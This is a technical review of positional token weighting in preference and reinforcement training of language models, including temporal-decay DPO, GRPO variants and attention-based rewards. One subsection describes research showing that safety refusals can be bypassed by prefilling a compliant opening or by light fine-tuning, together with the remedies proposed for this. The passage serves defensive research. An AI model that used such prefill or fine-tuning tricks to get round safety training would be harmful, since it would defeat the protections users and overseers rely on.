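Developers can also read probabilities from a judge instead of a one-word verdict. If $\theta$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the judge gives response 1 a probability of 83% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. One-word verdicts would contradict each other, but the average probability is 62%, which still favors response 1. Developers can also solve for $\theta$ and $\beta$ separately, but only if they have the log-odds from both orders.

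This is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) compared two ways of reading probabilities from judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter network. One used the ordinary probabilities of the answer letters, and the other used an output layer trained for making decisions, which their company, FuturixAI, built. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right, was 0.141 for the letters and 0.074 for the trained layer, so the readout affects how far a probability can be trusted. The experiment didn't measure sensitivity to the order of two responses, because the judges assessed one response at a time. Both versions also averaged over the order of the answer options.

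A rule for combining the two orders can also reduce accuracy. Soumik tested his tie rule on 200 pairs from LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark in which one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.5% to 60.0% for Llama 3.3-70B. All three losses remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The other two judges' losses of 1.5 and 4 points were not significant.

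Scoring explains most of this. LLMBar has no tied pairs, so a tie always counts as an error. When a judge's verdict flips with the order, a single call is right half the time on average, while the tie rule is never right. If the judge rarely calls ties itself, the rule should therefore lower its accuracy by about half its flip rate. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points would correspond to flips on about 22% of pairs. On the remaining 78% it would be right about 80% of the time, which is better than its original 73.4%. The rule is therefore harmful if every pair needs a winner, but it can be useful if developers can discard the pairs that flip. Soumik didn't test averaging probabilities, which would have kept a winner for almost every pair.

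### Order effects in human judges

People are also sensitive to order. In an experiment on debate, human judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If both orders were equally common, the judges sided with the first speaker 61% of the time, a first-slot win rate 0.11 above one half, and their overall accuracy was 52%, close to chance.

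In a debate, the second speaker can respond to the first, so changing the order may change the arguments as well as how judges weigh them. Even so, a gap of 22 points shows that order effects are not unique to transformers. In a transformer, order can affect the output only through the causal mask or the position encoding, but the size and direction of the effect can still depend on training or the difficulty of the comparison, as the reversals between prompts suggest. A judge's preference for one slot is therefore weak evidence of a fixed architectural distortion, and the direction of that preference in one setting is a poor guide to its direction in another.

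## Training experiments with fixed positional weights

Fixed positional weights have raised benchmark scores in several sets of training experiments, though some of the weights favor the opening of a response, some the ending, and some both. The experiments show which weight shapes helped on which tasks, and some also show whether the shape caused the improvement. None of the experiments measured positional bias before and after training, so they can't show directly whether the weights removed any of that bias.

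### Early weights in preference training

Shao and colleagues usually set $\gamma$ to 0.98 in the temporal-decay version of DPO. The first 100 tokens of a long response then receive about 87% of the total weight. The total can't exceed 50, however long the response is, whereas with flat weights it grows with every token. This limit matters because DPO tends to make a model's responses longer. Under plain DPO, pairs with a longer preferred response had larger losses than pairs with a shorter one, so they had more influence on training. Decay narrowed that difference.

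In the main experiments, each model generated five responses to every prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a training pair. The trained models were then tested on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 general questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical ones. In both tests, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval 2 also gives a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for GPT-4 Turbo's preference for longer responses.

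The gain depends heavily on $\beta$, the constant in the DPO loss that keeps the model close to its reference. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further away. Each cell below gives the raw AlpacaEval, length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard win rates, in percent.

| Model | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | Decay, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 / 47.6 / 42.4 | 48.3 / 49.9 / 45.2 | 47.4 / 53.5 / 47.3 |
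| Gemma-2-9B | 47.0 / 53.4 / 56.7 | 54.5 / 57.1 / 65.2 | 57.2 / 59.7 / 66.4 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 53.5 / 53.3 / 59.0 | 58.8 / 57.3 / 63.6 | 57.3 / 62.1 / 62.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 48.5 / 53.7 / 71.2 | 57.4 / 59.1 / 78.6 | 57.5 / 60.5 / 79.8 |

The paper's main gains, 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval and 3.3 to 9.7 on Arena-Hard, are for the three smaller models, measured against DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. Against DPO at $\beta = 0.01$, the same models gain 2.7 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval's length-controlled measure, and their Arena-Hard scores differ by −1.3 to +2.1 points.

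Shao and colleagues also tried four decay factors from 0.95 to 0.99 on each of these three models. All 12 runs beat DPO at $\beta = 0.01$ on length-controlled win rate, but only four did on raw win rate and three on Arena-Hard. Much of the gain over well-tuned DPO therefore seems to come from length control. With $\gamma = 0.98$, Llama and Mistral produced responses 12–14% shorter than with DPO at $\beta = 0.01$ and had slightly lower raw win rates.

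Gemma-2-9B is the exception, because its responses were almost exactly as long with decay as with DPO at 0.01, yet it still gained 2.7 points on both AlpacaEval measures and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. Unless these gains are noise, something other than length must explain them.

Decay can also lengthen responses. When the researchers trained on ready-made response pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset instead, all three models wrote longer responses with decay than with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. Gemma's responses were 13% longer, and its 6.7-point gain in raw win rate shrank to 2.2 points after the length adjustment.

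Human evaluators also preferred the decay model. Four evaluators compared responses from the Gemma decay model with those from the DPO model, in random order, on 200 questions from each benchmark. Counting ties as half a win, the decay model won 67% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 69% of the Arena-Hard ones. The evaluators judged accuracy, completeness and relevance, with no adjustment for length.

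### The scale hidden in the decay

By default, the exponent $t$ counts from the start of the prompt, so the first response token after a prompt of $\ell$ tokens has a weight of $\gamma^\ell$, not 1. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so this factor multiplies the whole comparison, which is equivalent to replacing $\beta$ with $\beta\gamma^\ell$. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and a 114-token prompt, $\gamma^\ell$ is about 0.1, which reduces a $\beta$ of 0.1 to 0.01. The default therefore combines heavier weights on early tokens with a smaller $\beta$, and a smaller $\beta$ improved plain DPO by itself.

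Prompt length also affects how much each pair contributes. With a 500-token prompt, the factor is about 0.00004, so the pair hardly affects training. Shao and colleagues tested a version that starts counting at the response, which removes both effects. It still beat DPO but did much worse than the default, and they concluded that the scaling factor is very important. To separate the shape of the weights from their scale, they would need a run with flat weights in which $\beta$ falls with prompt length in the same way.

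Scale may also explain the results of their comparison of four decay shapes on Gemma-2-9B. Head-only decay gives a weight of 1 to a fraction $\gamma$ of the response and 0 to the rest, while linear decay falls steadily to zero at the same point. The totals in the table are for a 400-token response, counting from its start and assuming $\gamma = 0.98$ for every shape. In the last row, each token counts as 0.1 because $\beta$ is a tenth as large.

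| Shape | Weight on token $t$ | Total weight | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, $\beta = 0.1$ | $1$ | 400 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| Head only | $1$ until $\gamma T$, then $0$ | 392 | 54.7 | 57.4 |
| Linear | $1 - t/(\gamma T)$, then $0$ | 196 | 54.5 | 59.4 |
| Exponential | $\gamma^t$ | 50 | 59.7 | 66.4 |
| Power law | $1/t^\gamma$ | 7 | 57.7 | 71.2 |
| Flat, $\beta = 0.01$ | $1$ | 40 | 57.1 | 65.2 |

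Shao and colleagues write that head-only and linear decay do worse than plain DPO. Their figures support this only against DPO at $\beta = 0.01$. Against DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for all four decay shapes, head-only and linear decay both score slightly higher on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

The rows with totals of 50 or less all score well above the other three, including the row with flat weights. If head-only decay used $\gamma = 0.98$, it kept almost the whole response, which would explain its similarity to plain DPO. The power law did best on Arena-Hard by almost 5 points, but Shao and colleagues preferred exponential decay because it kept responses shorter.

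They also tried factors slightly above 1, which make the weights rise. With $\gamma = 1.01$, all three models scored about the same as before training. With 1.02, training collapsed for Gemma and Mistral. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that early tokens are crucial, but the rising weights were also far larger. Over 300 tokens, the weights add up to about 50 with $\gamma = 0.98$ and about 1,880 with 1.01. The higher total acts like a much larger $\beta$, which keeps the model close to its reference and would explain why the scores barely changed. A fair test would reverse the decaying curve, so that the last token gets a weight of 1 and the total stays the same.

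The paper's theoretical argument for decay doesn't settle the matter. Let $S = (1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$ be the total weight over $H$ tokens, $R$ the largest possible reward per token and $D$ the average distance between the trained model's choices and the best ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's bound on how far the model falls short of the best policy is then

$$2R\,\big[(H - S) + D S^2\big].$$

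The first term falls as $\gamma$ rises and the second grows. The bound is lowest at $S = 1/(2D)$, if $S$ can reach that value. For 200 tokens, the best $S$ is 50 when $D = 0.01$, which gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.98. When $D$ is 0.0025 or less, the best $\gamma$ is 1, which means no decay. Shao and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer that the best $\gamma$ must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

### Shallow alignment as a weakness

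Shao and colleagues started from the observation that DPO changes early tokens the most, and chose to reinforce that pattern. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already described a similar pattern in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), but treated it as a vulnerability. They found that safety training changed models' responses to harmful requests mainly in the first few tokens. A model that had learned to open with a refusal would often comply if an attacker supplied the first words of a compliant answer. A little further fine-tuning could also undo the refusals by changing those few tokens.

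One of their remedies adds training examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Another protects the opening tokens during later fine-tuning, with the loss

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the safety-trained model before fine-tuning. Differentiating shows that the loss multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by $2\sigma(-\beta_t\Delta_t)$, where $\Delta_t$ is the logarithm of the probability ratio. This factor starts at 1 everywhere and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. If fine-tuning has tripled a token's probability, the factor is 0.2 for $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.95 for $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues use large values for the first few tokens and small ones afterwards, so the opening resists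 change while the rest of the response can adapt to the new task.

The designer fixes $\beta_t$ by position, but the resulting weight also depends on how far the model has moved during fine-tuning, so it is partly a positional prior and partly measured. The weighting preserves shallow safety training without deepening it, which is the role of the added training examples. A later method, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), works during generation by inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response, which prompts the model to reconsider whether to continue.

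Decaying weights could make safety training even shallower, because the model would learn refusals mostly from their opening words. Shao and colleagues didn't test attacks that supply the opening words of the response, and none of their benchmarks would reveal the problem.

### Late weights in math training

In math training, the evidence favors giving more weight to the end of the response. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on math problems and first tested how tokens at different positions affect accuracy. They picked tokens the model was uncertain about, replaced each with the model's next most likely choice, and generated 32 continuations from the original token and 32 from the replacement. Replacing tokens in the first 20% of a response changed accuracy substantially, but replacing those in the last 20% changed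 it very little.

This result seems to favor early weights, since the replacement test roughly measures forking value, and in Zhao and colleagues' theory the best weight rises with forking value. But when Deng and colleagues added a bonus to the advantages of early or late tokens, the late bonus gave higher accuracy than the early bonus or no bonus. It also gave longer responses, averaging 1,146 tokens against 904 with the early bonus. Deng and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning improved accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show whether late tokens carry a better training signal or the late bonus just makes the model reason for longer.

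The bonus for token $t$ is

$$b_t = \gamma\,\sigma\big(d\,m\,(x_t - n)\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the token's relative position from 0 to 1, and $d$ is +1 for a late bonus and −1 for an early one. Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. The paper gives $m = 15$ and $n = -0.5$. With these values, the late bonus hardly depends on position, since $\sigma$ rises only from 0.9995 to 1 over the response, and the early bonus is practically zero. But Deng and colleagues found that both versions made the model's choices more random, which a bonus near zero wouldn't do. The minus sign is probably a misprint. With $n = +0.5$, the late bonus is near zero in the first half, climbs steeply around the middle and stays near its maximum until the end.

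This bonus also differs from the weights GRPO variants usually apply because it adds to the size of the advantage instead of multiplying it. It therefore has the largest proportional effect where the advantage is small. If seven of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. A bonus of 1, as used in the comparison of early and late tokens, changes these to +1.38 and −3.65 at the end of the response. Updates from the right solutions more than triple there, while updates from the wrong one grow by only 38%. The eight advantages also no longer add up to zero, which Decugis and colleagues found can change how random a model's choices become.

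For their final method, Deng and colleagues reduced the bonus to 0.1 and used it for only 100 training steps, after the initial rapid improvement had ended. Average accuracy on four math benchmarks rose from 44.2% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.6% to 53.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.3 points on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 6.7 points there and lost 2.1 on AIME 2025. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so with eight attempts per problem, 1.3 points is about three answers out of 240. A measured weight that favored responses to which the model assigned high probability produced slightly higher average accuracy for both models.

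Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger comparison of early and late tokens in *Not only where, But when*. They first trained only on the last tokens of each response, then moved the cutoff steadily toward the beginning until every token counted by 80% of the way through training. A token's weight is therefore either 0 or 1, depending on its relative position and the stage of training.

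For Qwen3-4B, this schedule raised the average on four math benchmarks from 65.3% to 67.5%, and on three general reasoning benchmarks from 64.4% to 67.1%. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were about 1 point. Training on the first tokens before the later ones was unstable, and choosing tokens at random did considerably worse than going from late to early. The random version is a useful control because it should also work if the benefit comes only from training on fewer tokens at first.

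Zhang and colleagues explain the result by noting that whether a good opening leads to a right answer depends on how well the model finishes. In a hypothetical example, a model that often makes calculation errors succeeds 60% of the time with a good plan and 40% with a bad one. If it chooses each plan half the time, the forking value of the choice is 0.01. After training improves its calculations, the same plans might succeed 90% and 30% of the time, which raises the forking value to 0.09. The reward is then a much better indicator of the plan's quality. This would reconcile the two findings of Deng and colleagues, because an early token can matter most to the outcome even when it is better to train a late token first.

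### Rising weights inside the reward

In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and medical exams. Their method splits the model's reasoning into steps and scores each one by how much the reasoning so far raises the probability of continuing along a reference solution. It then averages the step scores into a single reward for the response, giving later steps more weight, so the weights can change which response scores higher.

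Zhong and colleagues increase the weights along a sigmoid curve to give the model a "grace period" at the start, when it may explore or correct an early mistake. This fits the evidence that process reward models can be less reliable on early steps. On DROP, the reading test, replacing the rising weights with a plain average lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 68.0%. Accuracy was 68.4% without any step scores, so the step scores helped only when the weights favored later steps.

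The difference may have little to do with the steps' positions. The last step is scored differently from the others, by the log-probability of the correct answer given all the reasoning, so rising weights also shift the reward from the quality of the steps toward the final outcome. Zhong and colleagues would have to give extra weight to the last step alone to separate the two effects. Their weights are also too close to equal to make a large effect likely. With five steps, a standard sigmoid of the step number gives the first step 16% of the total weight and the last 22%, compared with 20% each in a plain average.

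The size of the difference also varied among the three judges. It was 5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with a small trained verifier. Zhong and colleagues used one random seed. The weights mattered only for questions on which every sampled response had failed.

### More weight on both ends

AVATAR gives extra weight to the beginning and end of a response, which Kulkarni and Fazli justify partly by the transformer architecture. They argue that initial tokens act as attention sinks, and so as stable reference points for planning, while the model puts the answer together in the final tokens. The weighting therefore follows the U-shaped position bias instead of opposing it.

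The attention-sink argument also applies to the wrong tokens. The sink is normally the first token of the whole sequence, which belongs to the prompt. In AVATAR's tasks, the prompt also includes video, and often audio, so the response begins far from the sink. The attention a sink receives is also no reason to think that learning to generate it matters more.

Kulkarni and Fazli combined the weight with a replay buffer, which lets the model train again on its earlier responses. In one comparison, adding only the positional weight to GRPO changed the scores of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as follows.

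| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with U-shaped weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniBench | 45.4 | 45.1 | −0.3 |
| DailyOmni | 44.8 | 45.4 | +0.6 |
| AV-Odyssey | 31.3 | 31.4 | +0.1 |
| Video-MMMU | 48.1 | 49.0 | +0.9 |
| VSI-Bench | 25.9 | 26.5 | +0.6 |
| Video-TT | 43.0 | 43.8 | +0.8 |

The average gain is 0.45 points. The paper's margins of error for gains over the untrained model are mostly 0.3 to 0.7 points, so several of these changes could be noise. On OmniBench, where the full method beat GRPO by 3.7 points, the weight didn't help without the buffer. Most of the full method's advantage there comes from the buffer, which gained 2.4 points over GRPO with flat weights.

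The weight did somewhat better in other tests. In training on math problems with images, removing the weight from the full method lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 points on four benchmarks. On the hallucination questions in the WorldSense benchmark, the method without its replay component beat GRPO by 4.5 points.

Kulkarni and Fazli also compared five weight shapes, all with the replay buffer. Averaged over six benchmarks, U-shaped weights scored 45.0, linearly rising weights 44.4, falling weights 44.2, flat weights 43.9 and hump-shaped weights 43.0. The hump is the shape that should correct a U-shaped distortion of the training signal, but it scored below flat weights on all six benchmarks. This is some of the most direct evidence against using a hump as TI-DPO does, although the tasks and the loss differ.

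Differences in scale could still explain part of this. With the paper's strength setting of 0.3, the U averages about 1.1, and a hump made by subtracting the same curve from 1 would average 0.9. The rising and falling lines are mirror images and should have the same average, so scale shouldn't affect their comparison, and they ended only 0.2 points apart.

Kulkarni and Fazli also report that the average loss per token was roughly flat across positions under GRPO and U-shaped under their method, which they take as proof that the weight focuses learning. But this pattern follows almost directly from the formula. GRPO multiplies the same advantage by a probability ratio close to 1 at every token, so its loss should be nearly flat. The plot doesn't show how large the gradients were at each position, which one would need to know to correct for the architecture.

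### Opposite weights with similar results

GRPO-λ, the method of Parthasarathi and colleagues, comes in two versions that apply weights in different places. The simpler one multiplies each token's loss by a running sum that climbs toward 100. The main version instead replaces each token's log-probability with a decaying sum that includes the tokens before it. A token then contributes to its own term and to every later one. If all the terms share the advantage $A$, the total coefficient on token $j$ of a $T$-token response, counting from zero, is

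$$A\sum_{t=j}^{T-1}\lambda^{t-j} = A\,\frac{1-\lambda^{T-j}}{1-\lambda}.$$

This coefficient is largest for the first token and falls to $A$ for the last, so the main version favors early tokens as much as the simpler one favors late tokens. Parthasarathi and colleagues also tried each version with a U-shaped profile, which they call "both", instead of the ordinary profile, which they call "recent". The table gives the weights for a 500-token response with $\lambda = 0.99$, before any clipping.

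| Profile | Version | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | Main | 99 | 92 | 1 |
| Recent | Simpler | 1 | 92 | 99 |
| Both | Main | 500 | 92 | 1 |
| Both | Simpler | 1 | 143 | 184 |

None of these is U-shaped, although one of the profiles is. Parthasarathi and colleagues compared all four on two 1.5-billion-parameter models. All four beat GRPO in training accuracy, and the main and simpler versions did about equally well. The "both" profile sometimes beat "recent". If the position of the extra weight had produced the gains, reversing it should have made a clear difference.

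The gains probably come at least partly from what the variants share. All of them enlarge the gradients, which makes the penalty for drifting from the original model relatively weaker. Parthasarathi and colleagues also had to limit negative advantages to −0.1 to keep bad responses from destabilizing training. If one of four solutions is right, the usual advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 become +1.73 and −0.1, and the model learns mainly from the correct solution. The models moved further from their starting point than they did with GRPO. A run of plain GRPO with the same limit and a weaker penalty would show how much the positional weights add.

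The main version with the "recent" profile raised accuracy, averaged over five math benchmarks and several training datasets, by 1.2 and 2.8 points for the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, 5.8 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 2.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model's headline gain of more than 4 points comes from the dataset on which it did best.

### Why the best position depends on the task

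The table compares these results. Gains are in percentage points over flat weights, except for temporal decay, where they are over DPO at $\beta = 0.01$.

| Method | Shape | Stated reason | Task | Gain | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-decay DPO (Shao and colleagues) | Decaying | Early tokens contribute more | Chat | +1.5 to +4.8 length-controlled; −1.3 to +2.1 on Arena-Hard | Flat weights with $\beta$ scaled to match |
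| Positional bonus (Deng and colleagues) | Rising | Late tokens give a more efficient signal | Math | +1.2 and +2.1 | Flat bonus of the same average size; equal response length |
| P2S (Zhong and colleagues) | Rising, on step scores | Early steps need room to explore | Reading comprehension | +2.7 | Extra weight on the last step only |
| Late-to-early schedule (Zhang and colleagues) | Late tokens first, then all | Openings need reliable continuations | Math | +2.2 (4B), about +1 (8B) | Late weights that stay fixed |
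| AVATAR (Kulkarni and Fazli) | U-shaped | Attention sinks, planning and synthesis | Video and audio questions | −0.3 to +0.9 | U-shaped weights that average 1 |
| GRPO-λ (Parthasarathi and colleagues) | Decaying in the main version | Better credit assignment | Math | +1.2 to +5.8 | GRPO with the same limit on negative advantages and a weaker penalty |

Length explains part of the difference between chat and math. Early weights beat well-tuned DPO most consistently on a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, and two of the three smaller models achieved this gain with shorter responses. Late weights made math solutions longer, and a model that works through more steps has more chances to find and correct a mistake. In both cases, the weights changed length in the direction that the test rewarded. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-9B improved without any change in length.

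What the model can do before training may also matter. Shao and colleagues found that their chat models already predicted later tokens with probabilities of up to 0.9. If the rest of a response reliably follows from its opening, training can concentrate on the opening from the start, which would favor early weights. A model that still makes frequent mistakes in long calculations gets a poor signal about its openings and may need to learn to finish first, which would favor late weights. No experiment has tested this by training the same model with early and late weights of equal size on both kinds of task.

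Even within math, models differ in where they are most uncertain, so designers have no single uncertainty curve to copy. Deng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was most uncertain at the beginning and end of its solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B was most uncertain in the middle and least uncertain at the beginning. Qwen3-4B also writes much longer solutions, so a weight based on relative position would apply to very different kinds of text in the two models.

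These results are hard to explain if fixed weights work by correcting a bias built into the architecture. The chat and math models share the causal masks and residual connections that theorists say cause the U-shape. If a fixed weight worked by cancelling their effect on the training signal, similar shapes should help in both settings, and a hump should do well wherever that effect is U-shaped. Instead, the better shape changed with the task, the only hump in these comparisons performed worst, and two opposite weights in GRPO-λ worked about equally well.

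## Training experiments with weights measured from the models

A fixed weight applies the same curve to every response, although the useful positions differ between tasks and models. A weight computed during training can follow each response instead. The most direct comparison of the two comes from on-policy distillation, where a student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model rates every token in it. The rating is

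$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.2, the rating is −0.69, and training makes the token less likely.

### Guidance that gets worse along the response

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on math using a 4-billion-parameter teacher's ratings of all tokens, only the first 30% or only the last 30%. Using the first 30% worked about as well as using all of them, while the student learned very little from the last 30%.

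To find out why, the researchers had the teacher finish solutions that the student had started. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, until the teacher did hardly better than the student. The teacher's guidance gets worse because the student's text drifts away from what the teacher would write, and position is only a proxy for that drift. This "position bias" is a steady decline, unrelated to the U-shape, and a student whose text stayed close to the teacher's could get good guidance to the end.

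The 30% test makes late tokens look slightly less useful than they are. A student trained only on endings never learns to write better openings, so it keeps training on endings that follow bad ones. Giving it openings written by the teacher would show how much guidance on late tokens helps when there has been no drift.

GRPO on math worked better when training began with the last tokens. That doesn't contradict this result, because GRPO's reward there comes from checking the final answer, and the check is as reliable for a long solution as for a short one.

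### A weight based on accumulated disagreement

The paper derives its weight by assuming that training can move the student only a limited distance. The best distribution within that distance multiplies the student's probability for each response by

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and grows with the distance allowed. Applied token by token, this gives less weight to a token if the teacher finds the text before it unlikely. But the ratio is a product of one factor per token, so over a long response it becomes extremely large or small. Training got much worse with $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 1, and with very small values it only roughly matched flat weights.

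The researchers therefore replaced the product with a running sum of disagreement:

$$w_t = 1 + 0.5\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|}\right).$$

The fraction is the share of the response's disagreement that accumulates before token $t$. It starts at 0 and reaches 1 at the last token, so the weight falls from 1.5 to 1. Here is an invented five-token response, with a straight-line decay for comparison.

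| Token | Disagreement $\lvert A_t\rvert$ | Share accumulated before it | One minus that share | Weight | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The student makes an error at token 3, and that token keeps a high weight so that training can correct the error. The weight drops at token 4 because every token from there on follows the error.

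Dividing by the total means that the weights would be the same if every disagreement in the table were ten times smaller. A response that the teacher almost entirely agrees with therefore loses as much weight by its end as one that went badly wrong. Easy responses can keep high weights for longer, as the paper argues, if their disagreement comes late, but not if there is simply little of it. When disagreement is spread evenly, the weight is a straight line, which is practically a positional prior, and the paper acknowledges that the weight approaches this shape as training converges.

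### Measured weights against a plain decay

With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, accuracy on AIME 2025 after 10 training steps was 49.3% with the weight and 42.4% without it. By the end of training, the figures were 49.7% and 48.0%. The weight raised the average over five math and code benchmarks by 3.5 points at step 10 and by 1.8 points at the end. It mostly makes training faster. The final gains are small, but they appear on every benchmark and at every student size tested.

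The paper also compares the weight with fixed alternatives on AIME 2025.

| Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flat | 43.3 |
| Extra weight on the first 30% | 43.7 |
| Linear decay | 44.1 |
| Hand-designed schedule | 44.8 |
| Theoretical ratio, used alone | 42.1 |
| Accumulated disagreement, opposite signs cancelling | 45.9 |
| Accumulated disagreement, as in the formula | 48.9 |

The measured weight beats linear decay by 4.8 points, which suggests that adapting the weight to each response matters more than favoring early tokens in general. According to the text, this comparison used the 0.6-billion-parameter student, but that student never scores above 19.3% on AIME 2025 in the main results, and the scores here look much more like the 4-billion-parameter student's after 10 steps. If so, the comparison reflects early progress, and the advantage over linear decay may also have shrunk by the end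 of training.

The size of the difference is also surprising because, assuming linear decay also ran from 1.5 to 1, the two weights are always less than 0.5 apart. A good check would be to give each response the curve computed from another response. If accuracy stayed near 49%, adapting the weights to each response couldn't explain the gain. The practical formula's success is also not much evidence for the theory behind it, since the theoretical ratio did worse than flat weights.

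### Splitting a reward by attention

An older idea takes the weights from inside the reward model. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the attention from the reward model's last token to each token of the response. They averaged it over the last layer's heads (its parallel attention units), rescaled it to add up to 1 over the response, and split the reward in those proportions. If the reward is 8 and a token gets 10% of the attention, that token receives 0.8.

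They trained models with PPO on three tasks. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | Reward at the end | Even split | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, splitting the reward evenly achieved most of the gain, so weighting it by the reward model's attention added little. Attention mattered more on film reviews, where Chan and colleagues also tried weighting the reward by the attention of the model being trained. This did about as well as leaving the whole reward at the end. Both the reward model and the model being trained started from GPT-2 and should have similar position biases, so position bias alone probably doesn't explain the gain from the reward model's attention.

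Splitting a reward across tokens is not quite the same as weighting the tokens, because PPO credits each token with its own reward and all later ones. The "uniform" version, which splits the reward evenly, therefore favors early tokens. Over five tokens, it credits them with 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the reward, before PPO subtracts the critic's estimates.

This also weakens the paper's guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The proof assumes the final reward is already fixed when the model writes a token. But the reward assigned to token 1 depends on everything the model writes afterwards, and the later tokens get no credit for it. If token 1 received all the attention, the later tokens would get no training signal from the reward. The method can keep part of the reward at the end, which reduces the problem.

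### How sinks and the U-shape get into the weights

An attention sink comes close to this extreme case. Suppose the attention over five tokens is 0.60, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20. Token 1 gets most of the reward, but it might do so whatever its content. Averaging the attention at each position over many unrelated responses would test this. Suppose this average, a content-free baseline, is 0.60, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25.

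| Token | Attention | Baseline | Ratio | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.14 |

Token 3 is the only one that draws more attention than its position predicts, and the correction gives it the largest share. Token 1's share falls from 60% to 17%. However, dividing by a small baseline magnifies noise, and if openings do matter more in some task, dividing by the average also removes that real difference.

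Chan and colleagues avoid part of the problem by rescaling attention over the response alone. The usual attention sink is in the prompt, so this removes its share. Extra attention to the latest tokens remains, as do any sinks within the response.

More recent work confirms that attention is a poor measure of a token's influence. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, point out that attention multiplies a vector from each token, and that this vector may be short or may point away from the layer's output. They measure a token's contribution as

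$$c = \alpha \times \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert} \times \cos(o, v),$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention, $v$ the token's vector and $o$ the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token often drew a great deal of attention but contributed very little. The researchers then removed the tokens that each of four measures ranked as most or least important and recorded how much the model's predictions suffered. Raw attention was the worst guide of the four, even though they had left sinks out of the test. They studied language models, not reward models, but the arithmetic of attention is the same in both.

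### Following attention to the answer

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses attention, but traces it through the whole response. They treat tokens as points in a network and attention as the strength of the links between them. They argue that raw attention underweights early premises and overweights tokens near the answer, partly because many links lead to text that the answer doesn't depend on.

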